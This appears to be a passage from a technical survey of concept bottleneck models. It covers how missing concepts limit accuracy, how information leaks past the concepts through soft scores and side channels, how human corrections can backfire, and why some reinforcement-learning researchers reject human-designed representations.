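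Abel and colleagues also merged situations more and more aggressively in five small tasks. In a randomly generated task with 100 situations, the value of the policy declined smoothly, because many other policies were nearly as good as the best one. In Taxi, where the agent has to take passengers to their destinations, performance held until $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.025 and then dropped steeply. The agent could earn no reward once merging had removed information it needed to reach the goal. In tasks with a single goal, there may therefore be little warning before a vocabulary becomes too small. The researchers knew which situations were alike because they had solved each task first, an advantage that someone writing a vocabulary lacks.

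### Removing a concept on purpose

With ordinary data, nobody knows which concepts the vocabulary lacks, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of a missing concept from that of poor training. Skirzyński and colleagues avoid this problem by generating their robots from a known formula. Each robot belongs to one of two fictional types, and its body parts determine how likely each type is. Whether the feet are pointy or flat affects these probabilities most.

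The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. One vocabulary has seven concepts, including "pointy feet". The other imitates people who can name only what they have seen. It replaces "pointy feet" with a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training pictures, for twelve concepts in total. All ten shapes are equally common in the test pictures, so for 40% of the robots every foot concept is false, and the concept values don't show whether the feet are pointy. A simulated user then corrected every concept value to remove the effect of detection errors.

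| Vocabulary | Foot shape seen in training | Foot shape not seen | All robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes "pointy feet" | 93% | 91% | 92.0% |
| Lists six foot shapes instead | 92% | 77% | 85.7% |

An unconstrained network scored 88%, lower than the bottleneck model with the shorter list but higher than the one with the longer list. Almost all of the loss comes from robots whose feet the vocabulary did not cover.

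The researchers published their formula, so one can calculate the highest possible accuracy and compare these results with it. If body parts occur independently and equally often, the best possible guess is right 77.4% of the time without any information about the feet and 93.0% with it. The trained models came very close to both figures. For the longer list, the highest possible accuracy over all test robots is 86.8%, which is below the unconstrained network's score, so neither more training nor more corrections could have closed the gap. Both vocabularies also leave out elbows, which have a small weight in the formula, and this is why even the better list allows only 93%, while a model that knew every feature would reach 99%.

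The longer list failed even though each of its foot concepts was more specific than "pointy feet". In effect, it included six examples but not the property they shared with the other four.

### Shorter lists

In other experiments, researchers remove concepts without knowing beforehand which ones matter. Alshami and colleagues rank a trained model's concepts by how much each contributes to the correct answer and delete them in that order. If accuracy falls quickly, the model's decisions depend on a small part of its vocabulary. But the model has learned to rely on the deleted concepts and can't adapt to their loss, so this test can overstate how much worse it would perform if it had never had them.

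Hiding concepts before training gives the model that chance. *CI-CBM* (2026) describes a bottleneck model for image classes that arrive in successive batches, and trains it with a random part of the vocabulary hidden. With a quarter of the concepts left, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 48.6% to 46.5% on the similar TinyImageNet. Many of the concepts overlapped, so when "blue head" was missing, for instance, the model could use "blue eyes". Raman and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy in the bird data, where 80 well-chosen attributes performed within 0.6% of the usual 112.

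A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the remaining concepts were sufficient, because the missing information may have reached the prediction by another route. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), models with incomplete concept lists lost accuracy only when training held their concept outputs closely to the human labels. An incomplete list may also harm something other than accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that some bird models improved when a user corrected their concepts if the list was complete, but not if it was incomplete.

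Agents that act over many steps can lose much more. In Cart Pole, Raman and colleagues turned the position, speed, angle and rotation of the system into 12 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a speed exceeds some threshold. Two such concepts have at most four combinations of answers, so an agent that uses only two has at most four different responses for balancing the pole. Agents with two concepts never scored above 38 on a scale where 100 is the highest reward. With three concepts and detectors that were right 95% of the time, they reached 77.

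The researchers also varied the number of concepts and the accuracy of the detectors in a grid world with a locked door. With more accurate detectors, the agents learned faster. With more concepts, they reached a higher level of performance before they stopped improving. We would expect this from the proof, since only a change to the vocabulary changes that level.

### Judging a list before training

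Training a model for every candidate vocabulary is expensive, so Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a way to judge a list beforehand. They use a vision-language model, which can measure how well a phrase matches a picture. For each picture they take the 100 best-matching concepts and convert the scores into shares $p_j$ that add up to 1. They then compute the entropy

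$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

and average it over all pictures. If a single concept takes the whole share, $H$ is 0. If all 100 match equally well, it is about 4.61. A low value means that a few concepts stand out in each picture, which Tapli and colleagues take as a sign that the list suits the data.

They compared three lists on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Concepts that a language model had written for these classes scored 3.660, terms from Roman law 4.504, and random strings of letters 4.565. The difference was much smaller on the bird photographs, where the real attributes scored 4.305 and the Roman law terms 4.491. A second version of the measure, which first averages the scores within each class, ranked the lists in the same order.

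The measure can detect an irrelevant list of concepts, but it isn't designed to detect an incomplete one, because it depends only on how strongly the listed concepts stand out. Removing "switch on" from the 18 concepts of the switch game could leave the entropy almost unchanged.

Tapli and colleagues trained models on ImageNet100 with random strings in place of the relevant concepts. Accuracy fell by roughly 25 points, but only when the stage that predicts the concepts included a non-linear step. In a purely linear model, the choice of concepts made almost no difference because information could bypass them.

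Their results also show why the gap between a bottleneck model and an unconstrained one is a poor estimate of how much the vocabulary lowers performance. With relevant concepts, the bottleneck model scored 82.27%, while an unconstrained classifier using the same image features scored 91.30%. Training the bottleneck model to imitate the unconstrained one raised its score to 85.47%. Using a different vision-language model to score the concepts brought it to 90.12%. Most of the original nine-point gap therefore came from how the researchers trained the model and scored the concepts, although some of the improvement may again come from information that bypassed the concepts.

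### Using fewer concepts per decision

People can follow an explanation with five concepts more easily than one with fifty, so designers often limit how many concepts a model may use for one decision, even when the vocabulary is large. To measure how many a model uses, De Santis and colleagues multiply every concept's output by its weight for each class, take the absolute values, and count how many of the largest it takes to reach 95% of the total. They average this count over classes and pictures.

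The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models that use five concepts per decision, and the average over models that use 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. One set of models takes its concepts from a trained network, as De Santis and colleagues propose. The other uses an earlier method, in which a language model writes the list of concepts.

| Pictures | From a network: 5 | From a network: average | From a language model: 5 | From a language model: average | Unconstrained |
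|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73.7 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Skin lesions | 72.8 | 75.5 | 61.4 | 67.6 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet | 72.2 | 73.6 | 62.2 | 69.1 | 76.2 |

How much a short explanation lowers a model's score depends heavily on which concepts are available. With concepts from the network, models restricted to five concepts scored at most 2.8 points below the average. With the language model's list, they scored between 6 and 13 points below it. For skin lesions, that list included useless concepts such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show.

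Accuracy rises as the models use more concepts, but this may not be because of what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with meaningless names such as "bird pizza". The real concepts gave clearly higher accuracy at three to five concepts per decision, but about the same accuracy from about ten upwards.

### When a restriction costs nothing, or helps

The proof compares the best policies that exist, while a real system has to find a good policy from limited experience. Let $\hat V_g$ be the value of the policy that a constrained system actually learns, and $V_g^*$ the value of the best policy its vocabulary allows. Its total shortfall then has two parts:

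$$V^* - \hat V_g = \underbrace{(V^* - V_g^*)}_{\text{cost of the vocabulary}} + \underbrace{(V_g^* - \hat V_g)}_{\text{cost of imperfect learning}}$$

More data reduces the performance lost to imperfect learning, but not the performance lost to a limited vocabulary. An unconstrained system loses no performance to vocabulary, but it often has more to learn. Abel and colleagues note that the experience many learning algorithms need grows with the number of situations, which can grow exponentially with the number of objects in the task. Each yes-or-no concept doubles the number of possible rows, so 18 concepts allow 262,144 rows and 17 allow half as many. If the dropped concept was irrelevant, the system has less to learn and loses nothing. If it was slightly relevant, dropping it may still help while data are scarce, then hurt performance as data accumulate.

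A complete vocabulary can make this advantage very large. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on 600 pictures of filled-in Sudoku boards to classify each board as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid exactly when all 27 hold. The models could leave boards to a person but had to be right on 99% of those they classified. The concept bottleneck model classified 79.8% of the boards without help, while the unconstrained network classified only 2.6%.

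The two models differed in training labels and structure as well as vocabulary. The bottleneck model learned from 27 concept labels per board, while the network learned from a single label, and the bottleneck model's designers had built rows, columns and blocks into it. Still, the result shows how much a system can gain when people already know how to divide a task into parts. In a related experiment, the researchers reversed 30% of the training labels. The unconstrained network lost about 20 points of accuracy, a bottleneck model that had to learn the final rule lost about five, and one with the rule built in lost none.

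A longer list of concepts also adds risk, because a classifier can get each one wrong. If each of the 27 Sudoku concepts has an independent 1% chance of error, at least one concept will be misclassified on 24% of boards. With a 3% chance, that rises to 56%. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the digits harder to read, the share of boards with an error rose from about a quarter to more than half. The bottleneck model then judged 58.8% of the boards without help.

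Removing a relevant concept can even improve the results. Whether a robot has knees affects its type, but the pictures were so small that the classifier for knees did no better than chance. The second stage of the bottleneck model had been trained on true concept values, so it used these guesses as if they were correct. When the researchers forced it to ignore knees, the model's accuracy without human corrections went up. But knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting, so correcting every concept now added only one or two points, compared with about eight before. Removing such a concept may therefore help when nobody will correct the model's concept values, but it is worth keeping if someone will.

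## Can the missing information get in by another route?

A vocabulary limits a system's performance only if the system decides using the named concepts alone. Many concept bottleneck models do better than their concepts should allow, because information from outside the vocabulary reaches the answer through the concept scores. This leakage is usually a by-product of training, but some researchers deliberately build a second path for the missing information.

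### Two scores that both mean "present"

The two equally common kinds of knee X-ray from the previous section share all ten concept values but have true severities of 1 and 2. A model that uses only those values has a mean squared error of at least 0.25 on these X-rays.

A concept predictor usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and people read any score above 0.5 as "present". Suppose the score for "bone spur" is 0.91 on the milder kind of X-ray and 0.97 on the more severe kind. Both scores mean "present", and both are correct. But the second stage of the model receives the number $s$ itself, so it can compute

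$$\hat y = 1 + \frac{s - 0.91}{0.06}$$

which is 1 for the milder kind and 2 for the more severe one. The error has disappeared, although no concept on the list separates the two kinds. The concept accuracy is still perfect, so the usual check on a bottleneck model would not reveal the problem.

The leak also makes manual correction unreliable. If a radiologist confirms the bone spur by setting the score to 1, the formula gives a severity of 2.5 for both kinds. Almudévar and colleagues explain that developers usually avoid such extreme scores by substituting the 95th percentile of the training scores for a concept that is present, or the 5th percentile for one that is absent. If the 95th percentile is 0.97, the model predicts 2 for both kinds, so a correct confirmation makes the prediction for the milder knees worse.

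Researchers describe leakage with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Among these X-rays, knowing that a bone spur is present provides 0 bits of information about severity, while the score provides 1 bit, enough to decide between two equally likely answers. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept and $\hat C_i$ is the model's score for it, the score leaks information about the answer $Y$ when $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. It leaks information about another concept $C_j$ when $I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* introduces a separate measure for each kind of leakage.

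### Why training encourages leakage

Soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, make leakage possible, and joint training, which fits the concept predictor and the second stage together, rewards it. The usual penalty for a score $s$ on a concept that is present is $-\ln s$, which is 0.094 for a score of 0.91 and 0.030 for 0.97. If the model gave both kinds of X-ray a score of 0.97, the average concept penalty would fall by 0.032, but the error in the severity would rise by 0.25. Joint training multiplies the concept penalty by a weight $\lambda$, so the leak reduces the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below about 7.8. Scores of 0.96 and 0.97 can carry the same information with a smaller penalty, and the leak then reduces the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below about 48.

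Sequential training removes this reward, because the concept predictor is trained without the answers, but some information can still leak. Larger bone spurs may get higher scores and also occur in worse knees, and a second stage trained on the scores can learn to use the difference. In independent training, the second stage is trained only on true values of 0 and 1, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.91 and 0.97.

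Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trace these findings to Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022), who showed that soft scores can encode information about the task that yes-or-no values cannot. Havasi and colleagues proposed rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. In the knee example, rounding would turn both scores into 1 and remove the difference between them.

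Almudévar and colleagues attribute the problem to the training, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole picture and still meet the requirement. They therefore add a penalty that pulls each raw score, before it is converted to a probability, towards 3 when the concept is present and $-3$ when it is absent. They also add random noise during training, which makes small differences between scores unreliable.

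One of their tests used MPI3D, a set of pictures whose makers controlled properties such as an object's shape and position. The models had to name the shape. The researchers left horizontal position off the concept list, although it helped with the task, and then measured how much the models' scores reduced uncertainty about that position beyond what the true concepts already revealed.

| Model | Uncertainty about the position removed | Shapes named correctly |
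|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Bottleneck with the strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

Two other models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to the second stage were right 24.2% of the time. The listed concepts alone therefore seem to give about 24% accuracy, and most of the ordinary bottleneck model's 99.9% accuracy came from unlisted information.

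The scores also contained some information about the vertical position, which was useless for the task. So leakage can occur even when nothing rewards it, because neural networks don't discard everything they don't need. The penalty removed this information too, but it was much less effective on photographs. With the strongest penalty, the leakage measure fell from 18.5% to 17.6% on the CIFAR-10 pictures and from 3.8% to 2.4% on the bird pictures, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

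### When two stages are really one

In some recent models, the bottleneck disappears for a simpler reason. Suppose an image network turns a picture $x$ into a row of $d$ numbers, $h(x)$. A concept layer multiplies this row by a matrix $W_c$ to get the concept scores, and a final layer multiplies the scores by another matrix, $W_f$. The output is then

$$W_f W_c\, h(x) = W h(x), \qquad \text{where } W = W_f W_c$$

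This is a single linear classifier applied directly to the picture's features. If $W_c$ has rank $d$, which requires at least $d$ concepts, then a suitable $W_f$ exists for every $W$. The two-layer model can therefore reproduce any linear classifier on these features, whatever the concepts mean.

This explains why the choice of concepts made almost no difference in the linear models of Tapli and colleagues. The models classified photographs into 100 classes with more than 85% accuracy, whether the concepts were random strings or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and find it in several influential designs that take their concepts from language models.

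To fix this, they add a step inside the concept predictor that sets negative numbers to zero, so the two matrices no longer combine into one. The choice of concepts then matters, but the scores can still leak information.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model can also reach the right answer by marking concepts as present when they are plainly absent from the picture. Ordinary concept accuracy is a poor test for this when most concepts are absent from most pictures. If a picture shows 10 of 100 listed concepts, a predictor that marks all 100 as absent is 90% accurate.

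Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, therefore look at the concepts the model marks as present. For each picture, they compute

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \tilde z_m, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_m \tilde z_m g_m}{\sum_m \tilde z_m}$$

where $M$ is the number of concepts, $\tilde z_m$ is 1 if the model uses concept $m$ for this picture, and $g_m$ is 1 if the concept is really there. A model that uses five of 100 concepts, four of them correctly, has a sparsity of 0.95 and a precision of 0.8. Clarity combines these two quantities with the accuracy of the final answer.

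Panousis and Marcos found that models often achieved high accuracy by sacrificing precision. In a study with human participants, Clarity also matched trust in a model more closely than the standard measures did. But Clarity wouldn't detect the leak in the knee example, because "bone spur" is correct on both kinds of X-ray. Precision is therefore perfect, even though the second stage still receives 0.91 or 0.97.

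### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs. If leakage raises the scores on that collection, it affects much of the evidence about these models.

Saralajew and colleagues first tested classifiers that received no pictures, only the 112 attribute values an annotator had recorded for each bird photograph. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models on these photographs often exceed 70%.

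The same 112 attributes can also appear to be a complete vocabulary. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the true attribute values, and it was right every time. The difference arises because they followed Koh and colleagues in giving every bird of a species the same values, so the values identify the species. A model that recognises the species by other means can then infer all 112 values, including those for legs hidden behind a branch. Rounding the values to zero or one doesn't prevent this, because they can still identify the species.

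The species-level labels agree with the annotators' judgements of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. The bottleneck model that Saralajew and colleagues tested matched these labels 94.8% of the time, which it could not have done by marking only what each photograph showed. The individual judgements are noisy, since a single online worker annotated each picture, and a photograph may show shades of colour that a yes-or-no label misses. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling.

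To find out where the extra information enters, researchers limited how much of the picture could influence each part of the concept predictor, then trained a simple classifier to name the species from the resulting concept scores. With features drawn from the whole picture, the classifier was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17 pixels, and 16% with 9 pixels. Some of the decline came from worse concept predictions, because very small patches cannot show shapes or patterns. But at 33 pixels the concept predictions were still 90.4% accurate, so much of the lost information about species had probably come from elsewhere in the picture.

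Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised the figure for species from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is the trade-off the knee calculation predicts, on a much larger scale.

Even with small patches, the model often responded to the wrong part of the image. When it was trained on species-level labels, its strongest response for a concept about the body was near the body in only 18% of cases. It often relied on the head instead, which is a good indicator of the species and therefore of all its attributes. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the figure to 46%.

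### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, argues that researchers are wrong to try to eliminate leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage may be too inaccurate to use.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Suppose $C$ stands for the true concepts and $R$ for the unnamed part of the representation. *Sufficiency* requires that

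$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

so that the unnamed part supplies whatever the picture $X$ reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. *Localisation* requires the information that each concept provides about the answer to sit in the part of the representation that a correction changes. Otherwise a user could correct "bone spur" while another unit continued to carry the old value.

To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the error that remains after a simulated user has corrected every concept:

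$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

One experiment used a bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. It identified the right species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model restricted to the 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, while two restricted models that started from different random values shared 4.5. Without the extra term, the model with unnamed units shared only 2.0 with the restricted one, so the term had a large effect on how the model used the concepts.

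These are good results for usefulness, but they don't restore the guarantee. Hundreds of small weights can matter as much as five large ones, and the difference in accuracy means the two models disagree on at least a quarter of the pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But if a prediction depends only on the named concepts, those concepts do explain it, even when it is wrong, though they can't explain why some other answer would have been right.

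Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote a later paper showing that the two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, don't make corrections safe. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

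Suppose, for example, that the answer depends only on whether there is a bone spur, and that the detector is wrong on 10% of X-rays. An unnamed unit is 1 on exactly those X-rays and 0 on the rest. The second stage can learn to reverse the detector's output whenever the unit is 1, which makes its answer always right. If a radiologist then corrects any of the detector's mistakes, the unit is still 1, so the second stage reverses the corrected value and gives the wrong answer.

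The extra training term also covers only the case where the user has corrected every concept. A busy radiologist is more likely to correct two or three and stop. Verghese and colleagues tested this with 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, correcting the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the average error was at some point higher than it had been before any correction.

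They therefore added a penalty for each step that makes the prediction worse. If $S$ is the set of concepts already corrected, $i$ is the next one, and $\ell$ is the error in the answer, the penalty for that step is

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)$$

This reduced the share of sequences with a harmful point to 51.4%, and accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78%. The count includes any increase in error, however small, so the size of the harm also matters. On average, the largest increase in each test fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The method makes corrections much safer, but a user still can't assume that each one will help.

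### Side channels built on purpose

A side channel makes the leak official. The model computes a row of unnamed numbers $z$ from the picture, in addition to its concept predictions $\hat c$, and the second stage uses both:

$$\hat y = f(\hat c, z)$$

The 500 unnamed units in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model are a side channel of this kind, a design that goes back to Mahinpei and colleagues. In a related design, one part of the model predicts the answer from the concepts, and a residual part adds a correction computed directly from the picture's features. With either design, the model can be as accurate as an unconstrained network, and in the extreme case it can predict the answer without using the concepts.

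Concept embedding models mix the named and unnamed information more closely. They replace each concept's single score with a list of numbers, called an embedding. For concept $i$, the network computes two embeddings from the picture, $v_i^{+}$ for "present" and $v_i^{-}$ for "absent", and combines them according to the score $s_i$:

$$v_i = s_i\, v_i^{+} + (1 - s_i)\, v_i^{-}$$

When a user changes $s_i$ from 0 to 1, the model switches from one embedding to the other. Both embeddings depend on the picture, so the unnamed information is still present after the correction.

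Saralajew and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on the labels for individual bird photographs, and it named the right species 67.5% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the model's concept scores was right 52.2% of the time, while one that received the embeddings reached 68.6%. They also tested a model trained on species-level labels. Blurring the body part that a concept referred to lowered that concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the scores would often not have explained the change.

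### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra measure how far a model's decisions rest on its concepts by comparing its normal predictions with those it makes without the side channel. In a normal prediction, the model adds up the possibilities for the concepts $c$ and the side channel $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c,z)$$

To disable the side channel, they replace $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every picture, for instance the average over the training data. The picture can then affect the answer only through the concepts. If $y_x$ is the normal answer and $\bar y_x$ the answer without the side channel, the *sidechannel independence score* is

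$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x = \bar y_x]\big]$$

which is the share of answers that stay the same. If 850 of 1,000 answers don't change, the score is 85%. A standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the true share is within about 4.3 points of this estimate.

Havasi and colleagues had earlier estimated how much of the information needed for the answer is in the concepts. Debot and Marra object that a model can get a perfect estimate while ignoring its concepts, if the side channel repeats the same information in an unreadable form. Their own score would reveal the problem, because disabling the side channel would change the model's answers.

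They tested five designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits that the models had to add up. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digits, where knowing the two digits is enough to find the sum, and even when the model's second stage could have learned to add them.

Other models had a complete list of concepts but still needed the side channel, because their second stage was too simple. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, but the side channel can supply the combinations "only the first holds" and "only the second holds".

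Debot and Marra also train models with a penalty on the difference between the two predictions. For a model with a linear second stage on the celebrity photographs, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights for deciding whether a person was young from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. It also made the models respond more to corrections. The penalty can't help when the task needs the missing information, so the designer has to choose how much accuracy to give up.

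If 80% of a model's normal answers are "yes", a disabled version that always answers "yes" will score 80% without using the concepts. The score doesn't measure leakage through the concept values themselves, which Debot and Marra dealt with separately by rounding those values to 0 or 1.

### Side channels that respond to corrections

When a user corrects a concept, most side channels stay as they were, so they may still carry information that conflicts with the correction. Marcou and colleagues instead train a model to learn how the concept scores and the unnamed units vary together. If one concept score has variance $\sigma^2$ and its covariance with an unnamed unit is $\kappa$, then correcting the score from $\mu$ to $z^{*}$ shifts the expected value of the unit by

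$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma^2}\,(z^{*} - \mu)$$

If the concept score has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the unit, moving the score from $-3$ to 3 shifts the unit by 3. If the covariance is zero, the unit doesn't change. Marcou and colleagues note that their training doesn't guarantee a strong connection.

They tested the model with deliberately shortened lists of 22 concepts for birds and 9 for 50 kinds of animal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before any correction.

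| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded concept scores, no side channel | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| Side channel that responds to corrections | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Unconstrained network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |

On the animals, the two mixed designs nearly matched the unconstrained network and scored more than 15 points above a classifier that knew the true value of every listed concept. All these models used a linear final stage, so the advantage must come from information outside the list. The rounded model keeps the strict guarantee but loses more than 20 points by doing so. The score for the true bird concepts is high partly because the species-level labels contain information that a photograph may not show.

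Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised the new model's accuracy above 90%. Marcou and colleagues then enlarged the side channel from 20 unnamed units to 500. Without a training term like $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting concepts made almost no difference to the larger model's answers, but with the term it responded to corrections about as well as the smaller model. People can therefore still change the answer when the side channel is large, but only if the model is trained to respond to corrections.

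### Correcting a black box

In 2024, Laguna and colleagues went further and removed the bottleneck. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, they let a network use its own representation, then make it "intervenable", so that it responds when a person corrects a concept. Other researchers have evaluated concept-based models for intervenability by testing whether accuracy rises as a user supplies more true concept values.

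Espinosa Zarlenga reports a related experiment in which an ordinary image network, with no bottleneck, learns during its original training to accept corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga chose one unit in the network's second-to-last layer for each of 22 bird concepts, and added $L_{\text{int}}$ to the training, so the network also had to name the species when the true concept values replaced those units' values. The training didn't reward the units for predicting the concepts, and the rest of the layer could carry any information.

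The trained network became more accurate when a simulated user corrected the concepts. The chosen units had also come to partly reflect the concepts. A unit had a higher value for a picture with its corresponding concept than for a picture without it about 81% of the time, compared with about 94% in bottleneck models trained to predict the same concepts.

Such a network can use information outside the named concepts, as an unconstrained one can, and people can still correct it in human terms. However, the named concepts are no longer guaranteed to determine its answer. If it graded knees, a radiologist could correct it when it missed a bone spur and expect the grade to improve on average, but could not conclude from the grade that the network had used information about bone spurs in the first place.

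## Why do many reinforcement-learning researchers reject human-designed representations?

Many reinforcement-learning researchers expect human-designed representations to fall behind learned ones as computers get faster, so they would object to a concept bottleneck even if it leaked nothing and every correction worked. Sreedharan and Kambhampati call this view the dogma of the mainstream, and The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes the essay behind it as foundational in reinforcement learning. Neither source surveys researchers, so it is unclear how many hold the view, or how strictly.

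### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, begins his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. Yet researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program.

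Sutton then claims that general methods can turn extra computation into better performance, apparently without limit. Search and learning seem to be the two methods that do this. A chess program that searches can examine more positions on a faster machine, and a program that learns can train on more games. A hand-written rule, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file, gives the same bonus on any machine.

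The remaining premise is that building in knowledge always helps at first but later "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". Sutton gives three reasons: encoding knowledge leaves researchers less time for general methods, they become attached to the approach they have put work into, and the knowledge complicates their programs, which then benefit less from added computation. Only the last reason concerns the program itself, and Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle.

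The evidence comes from past cases in which search and learning beat methods built on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes once neural networks could learn better ones. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

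Four cases that Sutton chose can't establish a general law, and the first is less clear-cut than he suggests. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, points out that the 1997 program, Deep Blue, combined its search with roughly 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them drawn from expert knowledge. One gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might capture another, and Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen also objects that Sutton gives no time scale for his claim about which methods "ultimately" win. He guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a purely self-taught program in 1997.

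### Reward, experience and human language

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a related claim about goals. It hypothesizes that perception, language, planning and other abilities can all arise from pursuing a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. Go researchers used to divide the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and give each its own objective. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, received only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It still became strong in all these parts of Go, and combined them in a way that earlier programs had not managed.

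Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, also explain why designers can't supply all the knowledge an agent will need. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa and needed to know about polar bears or lions, ice or mud. The possibilities far exceed what any agent can store, so it has to learn what its own circumstances require. They accept that some knowledge must be present from the start, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent needs, and they note that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

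The hypothesis is about what the agent should pursue. The agent still needs adequate information, such as whether the switch is on in the switch game.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to language models. They argue that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to surpass them on many important tasks, and that a system rewarded by human judges can't discover strategies the judges don't appreciate. They therefore want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver repeated the point about human data in an April 2026 interview with WIRED, as rustj reports in *The Shape of the Ask*.

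Silver and Sutton accept that a system that writes out a chain of reasoning in words before it answers can in principle carry out any algorithm, because it can write down intermediate results and read them again. But they consider it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for this, and expect more efficient ones to exist. An agent that learns to reason from people can also pick up their errors. One that learned from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an agent must do the same.

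This objection differs from the complaint about a short vocabulary. A list of 17 concepts without "switch on" cannot express the difference between two boards, whereas written language can, though perhaps at length. The objection to language is therefore mainly about efficiency and inherited mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest some symbolic alternatives, so they object to human terms rather than to all symbols.

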